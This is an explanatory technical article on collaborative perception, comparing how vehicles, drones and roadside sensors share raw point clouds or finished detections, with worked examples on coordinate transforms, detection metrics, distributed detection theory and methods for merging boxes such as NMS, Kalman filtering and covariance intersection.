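# Collaborative perception: sharing raw sensor data or finished detections among vehicles, drones and robots

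## What can several machines perceive together that one cannot?

In collaborative perception, also called cooperative or collective perception, machines such as cars, drones, robots and roadside sensors share sensor information so that each can detect things outside its own view. For example, a parked truck may hide a pedestrian stepping into the road from an approaching car, while a camera on a lamp post across the street has a clear view. If the camera transmits its images, or just the pedestrian's position, the car can start braking before its own sensors detect the pedestrian.

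The helper can also be another car. *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a food truck that blocks a hatchback's view of a running child, while a second car with a clear view radios the child's movement to the hatchback. At the ITS World Congress in Atlanta, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) staged a similar scene with real vehicles, in which a roadside camera detected a pedestrian hidden by an emergency vehicle and an automated car yielded. In FHWA's simulations, sharing cut pedestrian collisions by up to 98 percent, though only in the specific scenarios tested. In earlier experiments, reported in *Demonstrations of Cooperative Perception* (2020), a car dealt safely with walking and running pedestrians using only a roadside unit's messages.

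The same kind of blocked view leads to injuries on ordinary streets. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A car at 17 mph covers 7.6 metres each second, and hard braking (say 7 metres per second squared) stops it in a little over 4 metres. If a sensor with a view behind the SUV had warned the car one second earlier, it could probably have stopped in time.

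### The limits of one viewpoint

Occlusion is the most obvious limit on what one machine can perceive. A camera needs a straight, clear path to an object, and so does LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing the return of its own light pulses. If a truck blocks the view, a better camera on the same car still can't see what is behind it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*, add that occlusion by other vehicles, roadside structures and street layout also shortens the period in which a car can anticipate a hazard.

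Range also limits what one machine can perceive. The scanners on the car and drone in *V2U4Real* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reach 200 to 250 metres at most, even on an empty road. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 106 papers, gives the example of an intersection where a vehicle on the far side is beyond a car's range, but a roadside unit can detect it and pass the information on.

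A LiDAR has trouble with objects well inside its maximum range because its measurements thin out with distance. The beams leave the scanner at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen in proportion to distance. One scanner in *V2U4Real* spreads 128 beams over 45 degrees of height. If the spacing is even, neighbouring beams are about 12 centimetres apart at 20 metres and about 49 centimetres apart at 80 metres. About 14 rows of laser points land on a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres, but only three or four at 80 metres. The horizontal gaps also widen fourfold, so the total number of points falls about sixteenfold. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving*, describe the same problem with cameras, where a distant object may fill only a few pixels and detectors make mistakes with so little information.

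A second machine nearer the object helps with all of this. Li and colleagues counted the laser points that fell on each labelled object. The car's own count fell steeply with distance, but the combined count from car and drone fell much less, especially beyond 50 metres. In the studies that Wan and colleagues reviewed, however, accuracy stopped improving once four to six agents were cooperating.

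### From measurement to map

What a machine can send depends on how it turns measurements into a description of the street. A car's LiDAR, for example, completes one sweep in a tenth of a second.

The scanner delivers a point cloud, the set of 3D points it measured in one sweep, usually with the strength of each reflection. Software divides the space into a grid, and a neural network called an encoder turns the points in each cell into a list of numbers. These lists, arranged on a grid seen from above, form a bird's-eye-view feature map. Training makes the numbers useful for telling cars and people from background, but they have no everyday unit. Another network, the decoder, converts the feature map into detections, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.

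Tracking then links detections from successive sweeps so that each pedestrian keeps one identity and their speed can be estimated. The tracker in *V2U4Real* predicts each known object's current position with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, and then finds the best pairing of predictions with new detections. Kerbs, walls and other stationary objects can go into a map, which machines can also share.

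The three ways of sharing cut this chain at different points. Huang and colleagues write the raw data as X, the features as F and the results as Y. For two agents, their equations come down to the position of one step, the merging:

| Way of sharing | Usual name in the literature | How the receiver gets its result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-data sharing | Early fusion | Y = decode(encode(merge(X₁, X₂))) |
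| Feature sharing | Intermediate fusion | Y = decode(merge(encode(X₁), encode(X₂))) |
| Output sharing | Late fusion | Y = merge(decode(encode(X₁)), decode(encode(X₂))) |

Whether machines merge their data before or after detection determines which evidence they can combine. Suppose three laser points from one car and four from another fall on the same pedestrian, and neither set is enough for a detection. If the cars share raw data, the detector can use all seven points. If they share only finished detections, neither car has a detection to send, so the pedestrian stays undetected after their lists are combined. *Cooper* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2019) shares point clouds for this reason, although raw data needs far more radio capacity than a list of objects.

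### One formula for all three

Researchers call the machine that receives the messages, and whose perception they are scoring, the ego agent. Its task has a common mathematical form whatever the messages contain:

Ŷ = Φ(X, M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ), subject to |M₁| + |M₂| + … + |Mₙ| ≤ B

Here X is the ego agent's own observation, M₁ to Mₙ are the messages from the other agents, and Φ is the perception network that turns all of them into a result Ŷ. The vertical bars give a message's size, and B is the communication budget. The aim is to choose the network's parameters and the messages so that Ŷ matches the true scene as closely as possible.

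In *Where2comm*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2022) state the problem for a whole group by adding up the scores of all agents, applying the budget to all messages together and allowing several rounds of exchange. When the budget B is zero, no agent sends anything and the formula describes ordinary single-agent perception. This gives every experiment a natural baseline and lets researchers compare very different methods by plotting accuracy against the amount of data sent.

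The formula is still in use, and *MirrorComm* (2026) has it in nearly the same notation. In *CoLC* (2026), the message starts as a full point cloud, which the method then tries to send using less bandwidth. In *HydraCollab* (2026), a message may hold features or finished detections, and the system chooses between them for each region of the scene. The formula has no term for a message that arrives late, carries the wrong position or is false, and these omissions matter as much in practice as what it includes.

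### Poses, boxes and scores

Merging data from several agents requires each agent's pose, meaning its position and orientation. A full pose consists of three coordinates and three angles (roll, pitch and yaw). Twelve metres ahead of the car is a different place from twelve metres ahead of the lamp post, so the receiver has to convert incoming coordinates into its own coordinate system. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors usually supply the poses. Drones make the conversion harder because they tilt more. In *V2U4Real*, the car's roll and pitch mostly changed by no more than 2 degrees between successive frames, while the drone's changed by up to 10 degrees.

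A detection is normally a bounding box, which gives an object's centre, length, width, height and heading. Researchers judge a predicted box by comparing it with one that human annotators drew. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, seen from above, and the predicted box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward. The two boxes overlap on 3 × 2 = 6 square metres and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 square metres, so the IoU is 6/10 = 0.6. An error of half a metre sideways gives the same result, since 4 × 1.5 is also 6. This prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as a false alarm and the real car counts as missed.

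Average precision (AP) combines many such judgments into one score. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If ten cars are present and the detector reports eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Accepting boxes with lower confidence tends to raise recall and lower precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, and papers often give it as a percentage. AP@0.7 is the AP when a box must have an IoU of at least 0.7 to count as correct.

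Li and colleagues used this measure to compare a car's detection of other vehicles with and without data from a drone. The car alone scored an AP@0.5 of 40.12 percent for vehicles within 50 metres and 15.54 percent for those between 50 and 100 metres. With the drone's data and no transmission delay, the best of nine sharing methods scored 33.26 percent for the farther vehicles.

Part of the gap comes from how the tests are scored. They count every object labelled in either machine's data, including vehicles the car could not have detected. The car scored 27.53 percent on this measure over all distances. In a separate test against the labels from its own viewpoint, it scored 67.06 percent with the widely used PointPillars detector. The two tests cover somewhat different areas, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of a street can be missing from a car's data without lowering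 its score against its own labels.

A higher viewpoint is not always better. When each worked alone with PointPillars, the drone detected vehicles better than the car did. But few of the drone's laser points land on a bicycle from 50 metres up, and it scored 41.61 percent on cyclists at an IoU of 0.5, compared with the car's 50.12 percent.

One weakness of AP is that it gives the same weight to a plainly visible car ten metres ahead as to a child hidden behind a truck, although only the child gives a reason to share data. Wan and colleagues argue that metrics borrowed from single-vehicle perception do not adequately reflect the purpose of cooperation. One alternative is to count only objects that the ego vehicle cannot see but the group can, and measure the share detected. Wan and colleagues could name only four studies that used such measures, so most published gains mix newly revealed objects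 with better boxes around objects the car could already detect.

### Two meanings of "early" and "late"

The terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" are also used for combining sensors on a single car. A car with a camera and a LiDAR can combine their raw data (early fusion), or detect objects with each sensor separately and combine the lists (late fusion). Those sensors are fixed relative to each other and send data by cable, whereas separate machines have to share data by radio while their relative positions and orientations constantly change.

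How a vehicle combines its own sensors is independent of what it shares with other agents. A car might fuse its camera and LiDAR data early, then send its neighbours only a list of boxes. This is early fusion in the sensor-fusion literature but late fusion in the collaborative-perception literature. Wan and colleagues avoid the confusion by classifying sensor type and collaboration type separately. Here, "early", "intermediate" and "late" always refer to sharing between agents.

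### From object lists to drones

Output sharing came first. A 2012 conference paper on "high-level fusion" between cars, listed in the bibliography of *V2X-PC* (2024), dates from this stage, when researchers merged object lists with Kalman filters and similar statistical tools. Standards from the European telecommunications body ETSI and the engineering society SAE followed, and according to Wan and colleagues they still support only output sharing. In May 2019 Chen and colleagues shared LiDAR point clouds in what they believed to be the first study of raw-data sharing for self-driving. *F-Cooper* (2019) moved to learned features within months, and most research followed. In Wan and colleagues' review, 71 papers concern feature sharing, 15 output sharing and 6 raw data. Industry moved more slowly, and Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that it still mostly used output sharing. Drones entered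 the field mostly through simulated data. In March 2026 Li and colleagues released real recordings from a car and a drone, with about 56,000 LiDAR frames, and they call theirs the first large-scale dataset of its kind. That claim depends on how narrowly the category is defined, since *AGC-Drive* (2025) had presented a large real-world aerial-ground driving dataset nine months earlier.

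## How does combining raw sensor data work?

In raw-data sharing, a single detector processes measurements from several machines as if one scanner had taken them all. The sender records a LiDAR sweep, attaches the time and its own pose, and transmits the points. The receiver converts the points to its own coordinates, adds them to its point cloud and runs its detector once on the merged cloud.

### From two sweeps to one cloud

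The timestamp lets the receiver pair sweeps taken at nearly the same moment. A car at 40 mph moves about 1.8 metres in the tenth of a second between sweeps. If the receiver merges sweeps that far apart, the car appears in two places. Huang and colleagues say that this need for synchronisation and the heavy use of bandwidth make the method less practical where communication is limited.

The receiver then uses the pose to convert each point. In *Cooper*, Chen and colleagues sent the scanner's mounting position, a GPS reading and the car's yaw, pitch and roll with every cloud. The conversion rotates each point and then shifts it:

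p′ = R p + t, where R = Rz(α) Ry(β) Rx(γ)

Here p is a point in the sender's coordinates and p′ is the same point in the receiver's. The vector t = (Δx, Δy, Δz) is the sender's position measured from the receiver, and α, β and γ are the sender's yaw, pitch and roll relative to the receiver. Each of the three matrices rotates the point about one axis. On level ground only yaw matters, and the formula becomes:

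x′ = x cos α − y sin α + Δx
y′ = x sin α + y cos α + Δy
z′ = z + Δz

Suppose x points forward and y points left. A second car is 30 metres ahead of the ego car and 8 metres to its right, in a side street, facing left across the ego car's path. So t = (30, −8, 0) and α = 90 degrees. The second car measures a pedestrian 12 metres ahead of itself and 2 metres to its left, at (12, 2). The rotation turns this into (−2, 12), and the shift gives (28, 4), so the pedestrian is 28 metres ahead of the ego car and 4 metres to its left.

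Chen and colleagues calculated the rotation angles by subtracting one car's inertial readings from the other's. This is exact if only yaw differs, but not always for a drone that also pitches and rolls. *AutoCast* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead converts points through a shared 3D map, using p′ = Tr⁻¹ Ts p. The matrix Ts converts a point from the sender's coordinates to the map's, and the inverse of Tr converts it from the map's to the receiver's. This works at any tilt, and each machine only has to work out its own position and orientation on the map.

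Merging the point clouds is the easiest step. The software combines all the points from both clouds, so two clouds of 130,000 points make one of 260,000, and it doesn't have to work out which points correspond. The detector then processes the merged cloud as it would one car's data.

In Cooper's tests, the merged point cloud took only about 5 milliseconds longer to process than a single cloud. But in *EMP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that detection time grew roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles, so they moved the merging and detection to an edge server, a computer near the road, which sends the cars the finished detections.

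### Why points merge more easily than pixels

A LiDAR return already has three coordinates in metres, so the formula can move it directly. A camera pixel has only a direction, so the object it shows could be at any distance. For example, a 1.7-metre person at 20 metres looks as tall in an image as a 3.4-metre statue at 40 metres.

To move a pixel into another car's coordinates, software needs the pixel's direction from the camera and an estimate of its depth. It works out the direction from the camera's calibration (focal length, optical centre and mounting position). A 10 percent error in depth misplaces an object 40 metres away by 4 metres.

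Calibration matters even on one car. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes aligning a car's camera with its LiDAR either by projecting the laser points into the image or by building a dense depth map from them. According to this survey, combining raw data is more sensitive to precise calibration than combining features. With two cars, errors in the calibration of both cameras and in the cars' relative pose affect the result.

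Chen and colleagues add that software can combine images only if they clearly overlap, while point clouds need no overlap. Stereo cameras avoid part of the problem by estimating depth from two lenses, and Qiu and colleagues describe an earlier system, AVR, in which two vehicles exchanged point clouds made this way. Ordinary images are still better than point clouds for recognising what an object is. In Cooper's design, a car could locate a licence plate in the merged cloud and then request only that part of the other car's image.

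### Six returns and six returns

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian only if it gets at least 10 laser returns from the body, and two cars with partial views get 6 each. Neither car has a detection to share, but the merged point cloud has 12 returns, so a detector run on it reports the pedestrian.

In a car park test using a scanner with only 16 beams, Chen and colleagues' detector found three cars in one merged cloud that it had missed in both original sweeps. *EMP* describes a similar case, in which a broken-down car is so far ahead of three others that they may detect it only by merging their points.

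Real detectors have no fixed cut-off at 10 points. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SGCP*, model accuracy as a function f of the number of laser points per square metre. If two cars measure densities ρ₁ and ρ₂ on the same spot, the two ways of sharing give:

- raw-data sharing: f(ρ₁ + ρ₂)
- output sharing: the larger of f(ρ₁) and f(ρ₂)

For the pedestrian, this is the difference between f(12) and f(6). The function rises quickly while points are scarce and then levels off, so a second set of points adds little to an object that one car has already measured densely. Cooper's results fit this pattern. Confidence scores mostly rose by no more than 10 percent for objects detected in at least one of the single sweeps, but rose by at least 50 percent for objects missed in both.

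The same example works with evidence instead of returns. Detection theory measures evidence by a log-likelihood ratio:

score = ln [ P(data if a pedestrian is there) / P(data if not) ]

In Blum's *Sensor Networking for Detection*, the best possible test for independent sensors adds their scores and compares the total with a threshold. The threshold that minimizes errors is the logarithm of the prior odds against a pedestrian being present.

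Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds a threshold of 3, which corresponds to prior odds of about 20 to 1 against a pedestrian being present. Two cars each collect data with a score of 2, meaning the data are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely with a pedestrian present as without. Either car's data alone raise the probability of a pedestrian from about 5 percent to 27 percent, so neither car reports one. A central detector that receives both cars' data adds the scores to get 4, which raises the probability to 73 percent, so it reports the pedestrian.

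### What a threshold throws away

Information theory has a general result behind these examples, the data-processing inequality. Let S be the scene, X the raw data and Y the detector's output. The mutual information I(S; X) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. The information that X and Y together hold about the scene can be split in two ways:

I(S; X) + I(S; Y | X) = I(S; Y) + I(S; X | Y)

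The detector computes Y from X alone, so Y adds nothing once X is known, and I(S; Y | X) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X). The output therefore never holds more information about this particular scene than the data did, although the detector can make that information easier to use.

However, processing does not have to lose anything relevant. If each car sent its score of 2 for that spot, the receiver could add the scores and reach the same decision as with the raw data. The loss comes from the threshold, because a car sends nothing whether its score is 2 or −5, even though 2 is fairly strong evidence for a pedestrian and −5 is strong evidence against one.

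Engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended classical detection theory to separate sensors that work as a team. According to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007), this was the seminal work in a field motivated by radar networks, where sending data was so expensive that designers compressed it at each site.

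In *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis repeats an example from Tenney and Sandell in which two sensors each choose between two hypotheses. The penalty is 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong and k, a number larger than 2, if both are wrong. If k were 2, the penalties would add up and designers could set each sensor's threshold separately. Because k is larger, the best threshold for one sensor depends on the rule used at the other.

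Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* that a fusion centre performs worse when it receives only summaries than when it receives everything, because it has only partial information. They add that well-designed processing at the sensors can make the loss small. Tsitsiklis points out that the best messages for sensors to send may be poor decisions when judged on their own.

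In the pedestrian example, each car could send a "maybe" whenever its score reached 1.5, and the receiver could report a pedestrian whenever it had received two. Two such scores add up to at least 3, so this rule finds the pedestrian. It still misses some cases that a central detector would catch, such as scores of 2.9 and 0.5.

Chamberland and Veeravalli argue that, in most detection problems, a few bits capture most of the information in an observation. For some standard types of signal, a network with a fixed communication capacity performs better with many sensors sending one bit each than with fewer sensors sending more detail.

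This is a serious argument against sending raw data, but it applies to simpler problems than driving. Those sensors all answer the same yes-or-no question, and the theory assumes a large number of them. A car has to find an unknown number of objects in unknown places, often with only one or two helpers. It may also need the same data for other tasks, such as finding where the road is clear. Raw points can be used for all of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues note in *EMP* that sharing raw points also avoids mismatched categories, as when one car's software outputs "car" and another's outputs "sedan".

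### When the merged cloud disappoints

The information argument compares the best possible use of raw data with the best possible use of outputs. It also depends on correct alignment, because a large enough position error would make one pedestrian with 12 returns look like two faint ones with 6 each.

Adding scores also assumes that the two observations are independent given whether a pedestrian is present. Tsitsiklis explains that this holds when sensors look for a known signal through separate noise, and fails when the noise is shared or the signal is unknown. For example, if a pedestrian's dark coat reflects little laser light, both scanners get weak returns for the same reason. A central detector could account for this shared cause if its model included it, but adding the scores would not.

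A detector trained on point clouds from single cars may use a merged cloud badly, even though the merged cloud holds more information. In a single car's cloud, distant objects have few points and the scan lines form rings around that car. The network learns these patterns, and merging breaks them. A pedestrian 80 metres away may have a hundred points because another car is close to them, and the rings from the two scanners cross.

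Chen and colleagues designed their detector, SPOD, for point clouds of very different densities. It first projects the points onto a sphere to represent them more compactly, and it skips empty cells when computing features. But their evidence for mixed clouds is limited. In the tests on KITTI, a public dataset recorded with a 64-beam scanner, they used the same car's sweep from two seconds later in place of a second car's. They did not merge clouds from different types of scanner because they had no suitable data.

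According to *S2S-Net* (2025), sharing raw data and sharing features both work less well when scanners differ in resolution and field of view, and earlier datasets contained only one type of sensor. Scanners can also record different things. In the real recordings of *Mixed Signals* (2025), two of the vehicles' LiDARs do not measure the strength of each reflection, so part of a merged cloud lacks a value that a detector may expect. Sharing still beat single-vehicle detection for every class of object in that dataset.

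An obvious remedy is to train detectors on merged point clouds, which simulators can produce in large numbers. However, simulated clouds often differ from real ones in beam pattern, missing points and how objects look. According to *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026), detectors frequently perform worse in a new domain, even after training on realistic data.

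### Sending only part of the cloud

Full point clouds quickly overload a radio link, so all three of the original systems can send only part of a cloud. Each system selects that part by different rules, which determine which benefits of raw data it keeps.

In Cooper, cars leave buildings and trees out of the data they share, because each car can map these for itself over several trips. What else they share depends on the traffic situation. Two cars passing in opposite directions exchange whole sweeps, while cars at a junction exchange 120-degree forward views. When one car follows another, only the leader sends its forward view. Chen and colleagues considered one sweep per second enough, although a car at 40 mph travels almost 18 metres in that time.

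EMP assigns each patch of road to the nearest car, since laser points are densest close to the scanner. The server then moves the boundaries so that cars with faster connections upload larger areas. It gives each car a weight r in proportion to its bandwidth and draws the boundary between two cars where

d₁² − r₁² = d₂² − r₂²

with d₁ and d₂ the distances to the cars. For two cars 40 metres apart with weights of 20 and 10 metres, the boundary is 23.75 metres from the better-connected car instead of 20. Each car first uploads the area that its neighbours are least able to cover. If its connection slows, the neighbours fill in the rest in less detail, and the server broadcasts a stop signal once it has the whole scene.

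This division loses most of the benefit in the 6 + 6 example, because each car uploads only its own patch and the pedestrian's 6 returns from the farther car never reach the server. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that vehicle detection accuracy was only 0.1 to 2.2 percent lower than when cars uploaded full clouds. Their scenes came from a video game, and most of the benefit of combining data there probably came from wider coverage rather than extra points on the same object. Accuracy might fall more for pedestrians, who produce fewer returns each.

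AutoCast selects individual objects. The sender lays a fine grid over its point cloud and, without running a neural network, groups neighbouring cells that contain points above the road surface into one object. Even a few points can therefore count as an object, but a child on the pavement does not count until they step into the road. The sender then traces rays from the receiver's position to find which objects are hidden behind others. It also compares each object's predicted path with the receiver's planned route and treats the object as relevant if the two could collide.

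Only objects that are both hidden and relevant are scheduled for transmission. Each object's priority is the number of cars that need it divided by the size of its data. If three cars need a truck's 200 points and one car needs a pedestrian's 20, the priorities are 3/200 = 0.015 and 1/20 = 0.05, so the pedestrian's points are sent first. If a message is lost, the receiver shifts the last points it received for that object according to the object's estimated speed and heading.

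AutoCast's test for visibility is purely geometric, so the system shares data on objects hidden from the receiver but not on objects in plain view that produce few sensor returns. For example, a distant pedestrian in the open counts as visible to the receiver even with only 6 returns, so the sender does not share its own 6.

In SGCP, cars form small clusters, and each cluster's leader requests points from the grid cells where a function f predicts they will improve detection most. For example, it requests points for a pedestrian covered by only a few, but not for a truck that already has many. The leader merges the points, runs the detector, and broadcasts only the finished detections to other vehicles.

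## How are finished detections combined?

In output sharing, each machine runs its own detector and sends only a list of the objects it found. The receiver converts the objects' bounding boxes to its own coordinates, moves them to a common time, matches them with its own boxes, merges the matches and tracks the results. Boban, Bazzi and colleagues note in *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) that this approach works even between machines with different sensors. However, the receiver cannot check the evidence behind a box, so it has to decide how far to trust each one.

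### Same place, same time, same object

A box's centre needs the same conversion as a laser point. The box's heading and the uncertainty in its position also rotate, by 90 degrees in the earlier side-street example, while its size stays the same. In that example, if the sender's error is about 1 metre in distance and 0.2 metres sideways, the ego car's is about 1 metre sideways and 0.2 metres in distance.

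The receiver then moves each box to the present. Boban and colleagues describe a common method that assumes constant acceleration:

p(t + Δt) = p(t) + v Δt + ½ a Δt²

Here p is position, v is velocity, a is acceleration and Δt is the age of the measurement. A cyclist riding steadily at 5 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. The method depends on good speed estimates, since an error of 1 metre per second would misplace this cyclist by 0.3 metres.

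Next, the receiver decides which boxes show the same object. It can use their overlap (IoU) or compare the gap between their centres with the expected error. In one dimension, with independent errors, the second test is:

d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The variances σ₁² and σ₂² measure the uncertainty of the two positions. For two measurements of the same object, d² exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. If two centres are 2 metres apart and each has a variance of 1, d² is 2, which is below 3.84, so the boxes match. If each variance is 0.25 instead, d² is 8, and the receiver treats the boxes as two objects.

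Choosing all the pairs together is safer than choosing them one at a time. Suppose two pedestrians stand at 0 and 3 metres along a pavement, and a sender with a 2-metre position error reports them at 2 and 5 metres. Taking the closest pair first matches the pedestrian at 3 with the report at 2, which leaves the pedestrian at 0 with the report at 5. Choosing the pairs with the smallest total distance correctly matches 0 with 2 and 3 with 5.

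### Three boxes, one car

The simplest way to merge boxes is non-maximum suppression (NMS). The receiver puts all boxes in one list, keeps the most confident one, and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU. It then repeats this with the boxes that remain.

Suppose three machines detect the same car, which is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the IoU threshold is 0.3:

| Box | Confidence | Centre along the road | IoU with box A | Result |
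|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 m | – | kept |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 m ahead | 7/9 = 0.78 | deleted |
| C | 0.6 | 2.5 m behind | 3/13 = 0.23 | kept |

Box C overlaps A too little, so the ego car lists two cars where there is only one. A threshold of 0.15 would remove this duplicate, but it could also remove correct detections of people. If two pedestrians have boxes 0.6 metres square and their centres are 0.4 metres apart, the IoU is 0.2, so NMS would delete one of the boxes.

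Small objects are also more likely to end up with duplicate boxes. A half-metre error along the road lowers the IoU to 0.78 for the car but to 0.09 for a pedestrian.

### Averaging and tracking

NMS throws away box B, although B is a second measurement of the car's position. Weighted averaging uses both. If their errors are independent, the best weights are the inverses of the variances:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)
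σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose box A has a variance of 1, and box B, from a machine much closer to the car, has a variance of 0.25. The average is 0.4 metres ahead of A with a variance of 0.2, whereas NMS would keep A's position and its variance of 1. Confidence scores are a poor substitute for variances here, because a detector can give a high score to a car that is almost certainly there but whose position is uncertain. Averaging also makes matching errors worse. If the receiver wrongly matches two pedestrians who are a metre apart, it reports one person in the empty space halfway between them.

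A Kalman filter extends this averaging over time. It predicts where a known object should be now, which increases the variance, and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement z:

K = P / (P + R), x_new = x + K (z − x), P_new = (1 − K) P

P is the variance of the prediction x, and R is the variance of the measurement. If A is the prediction and B the measurement, K is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the result is again 0.4 metres with a variance of 0.2. But the filter also keeps the object in memory, so if a message is lost, the track continues on its predicted path with growing uncertainty, while NMS on the latest boxes would lose the object at once.

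### If either agent reports an object

NMS and averaging both normally keep an object that only one machine reported. This lets a car account for a pedestrian its own sensors cannot detect, but it also keeps the other machines' false alarms.

Suppose each of two agents detects a pedestrian with probability 0.6 and reports a pedestrian in an empty spot with probability 0.05. If their errors are independent, reporting an object whenever either agent does gives:

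- detection: 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84
- false alarm: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

Suppose each agent has a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and their errors are independent. If a report from either of two agents is enough, the detection rate rises from 60 to 84 percent, and the false-alarm rate almost doubles. With five agents, the rates are 99 percent and 23 percent. Requiring both of two agents to report an object cuts false alarms to 0.25 percent, but it also cuts detections to 36 percent and would delete every object that only one of them can see.

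Tracking offers a better compromise. If the receiver accepts an object only when at least two of three sweeps include a report of it from either agent, the detection rate is 93 percent and the false-alarm rate is 2.7 percent. These figures assume that errors in successive sweeps are independent, which is optimistic. A bush that looks like a pedestrian in one sweep will probably look like one in the next, and a dark coat can hide its wearer from both agents in every sweep.

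### Counting the same evidence twice

The averaging formula can badly understate the variance when two estimates come from the same evidence. Suppose car A tracks a cyclist with a position variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 metres). It sends the track to car B, which cannot see the cyclist but stores the track and sends it on. When the track comes back, car A treats it as a new measurement and calculates a variance of 1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2. If this happens again, the variance falls to 1, although no sensor has measured the cyclist since the first message.

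This false precision can create a duplicate track. Suppose car A's LiDAR now measures the cyclist 4 metres from the track, with a variance of 1. With the correct track variance of 4, the matching test gives d² = 16/5 = 3.2, and the car accepts the measurement. With the false variance of 2, it gives 16/3 = 5.3, so the car rejects the match and starts a second track for the same cyclist.

Double counting can also inflate the estimated probability that an object exists. With the detection rates above, a report is 0.6/0.05 = 12 times as likely when a pedestrian is there as when none is. If the prior odds are 20 to 1 against, one report raises the probability to 38 percent and two independent reports raise it to 88 percent. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 38 percent.

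Such loops are possible under ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), the European standard for sharing detections. A vehicle may store received objects in the same local database as its own detections and draw on that database when it writes messages. One remedy is to label every measurement with its origin and count each one only once, but then every machine has to pass on these labels.

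Julier and Uhlmann published a simpler remedy, covariance intersection, in 1997. It combines two estimates without knowing how far their errors are related:

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹
x = P [ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂]

P₁ and P₂ are the covariance matrices of the two estimates, which hold their variances and correlations. The receiver chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, to make P as small as possible, for example by minimizing the sum of its variances. If P₁ and P₂ don't understate the errors of their estimates, P doesn't understate the error of the combined estimate, however strongly the two estimates' errors are correlated.

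For the cyclist, both variances are 4, so 1/P = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4 for any ω. The variance stays at 4, and the returning track does not change the estimate.

The drawback is that the method is just as conservative when the evidence really is new. If car B had measured the cyclist itself, the correct variance would be 2, but covariance intersection would still give 4. For a single number such as distance, the result is never more precise than the better of the two inputs.

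Covariance intersection can do better in two dimensions. Suppose two cameras view a cyclist at right angles, and each has a variance of 1 sideways and 9 in depth. With ω = ½, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, which is much less overall uncertainty than either camera has alone. The ordinary formula would give 0.9 if the errors were independent. In this form the method protects only estimates such as position and speed, so the receiver still needs another way to recognise a repeated report of a false alarm.

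### When sharing made detection worse

Sharing finished detections can lower accuracy. In *CoSDH*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a baseline detector on DAIR-V2X, a dataset of real recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors. Its AP@0.7 fell from 55.46 percent without sharing to 50.47 percent when they added the other agent's boxes and applied NMS. This result is a counterexample to Wan and colleagues' claim that every type of sharing consistently outperforms single-vehicle perception.

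At the looser IoU threshold of 0.5, sharing raised the score from 66.51 to 67.86 percent. This suggests that many of the added boxes marked real vehicles but were too far out of place to pass the stricter test. Xu and colleagues blame naive merging, which adds low-confidence false alarms and lets worse boxes from other agents replace the ego agent's better ones.

Suppose the ego car's box has a confidence of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.8 with the real vehicle, while the sender's box has a confidence of 0.8 but an IoU of 0.6. NMS keeps the sender's box because it is more confident. Under AP@0.7, sharing turns a correct detection into a false alarm and a miss.

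To fix this, Xu and colleagues discard other agents' boxes with a confidence below 0.3 and multiply the confidence of the rest by 0.8. In the example, this lowers the sender's confidence from 0.8 to 0.64, so the ego car's better box is kept. If the ego car cannot see the vehicle, it has no competing box, so the sender's box stays on the list with its lower score.

They justify this discount by noting that, in their system, the ego agent's boxes have already benefited from shared features. The argument is weaker when agents share only boxes. A sender 10 metres from a vehicle will often locate it better than an ego car 80 metres away, and a fixed discount ignores this. The right discount also seems to vary. Xu and colleagues used 0.9 on two simulated datasets but chose 0.8 for DAIR-V2X because it is harder.

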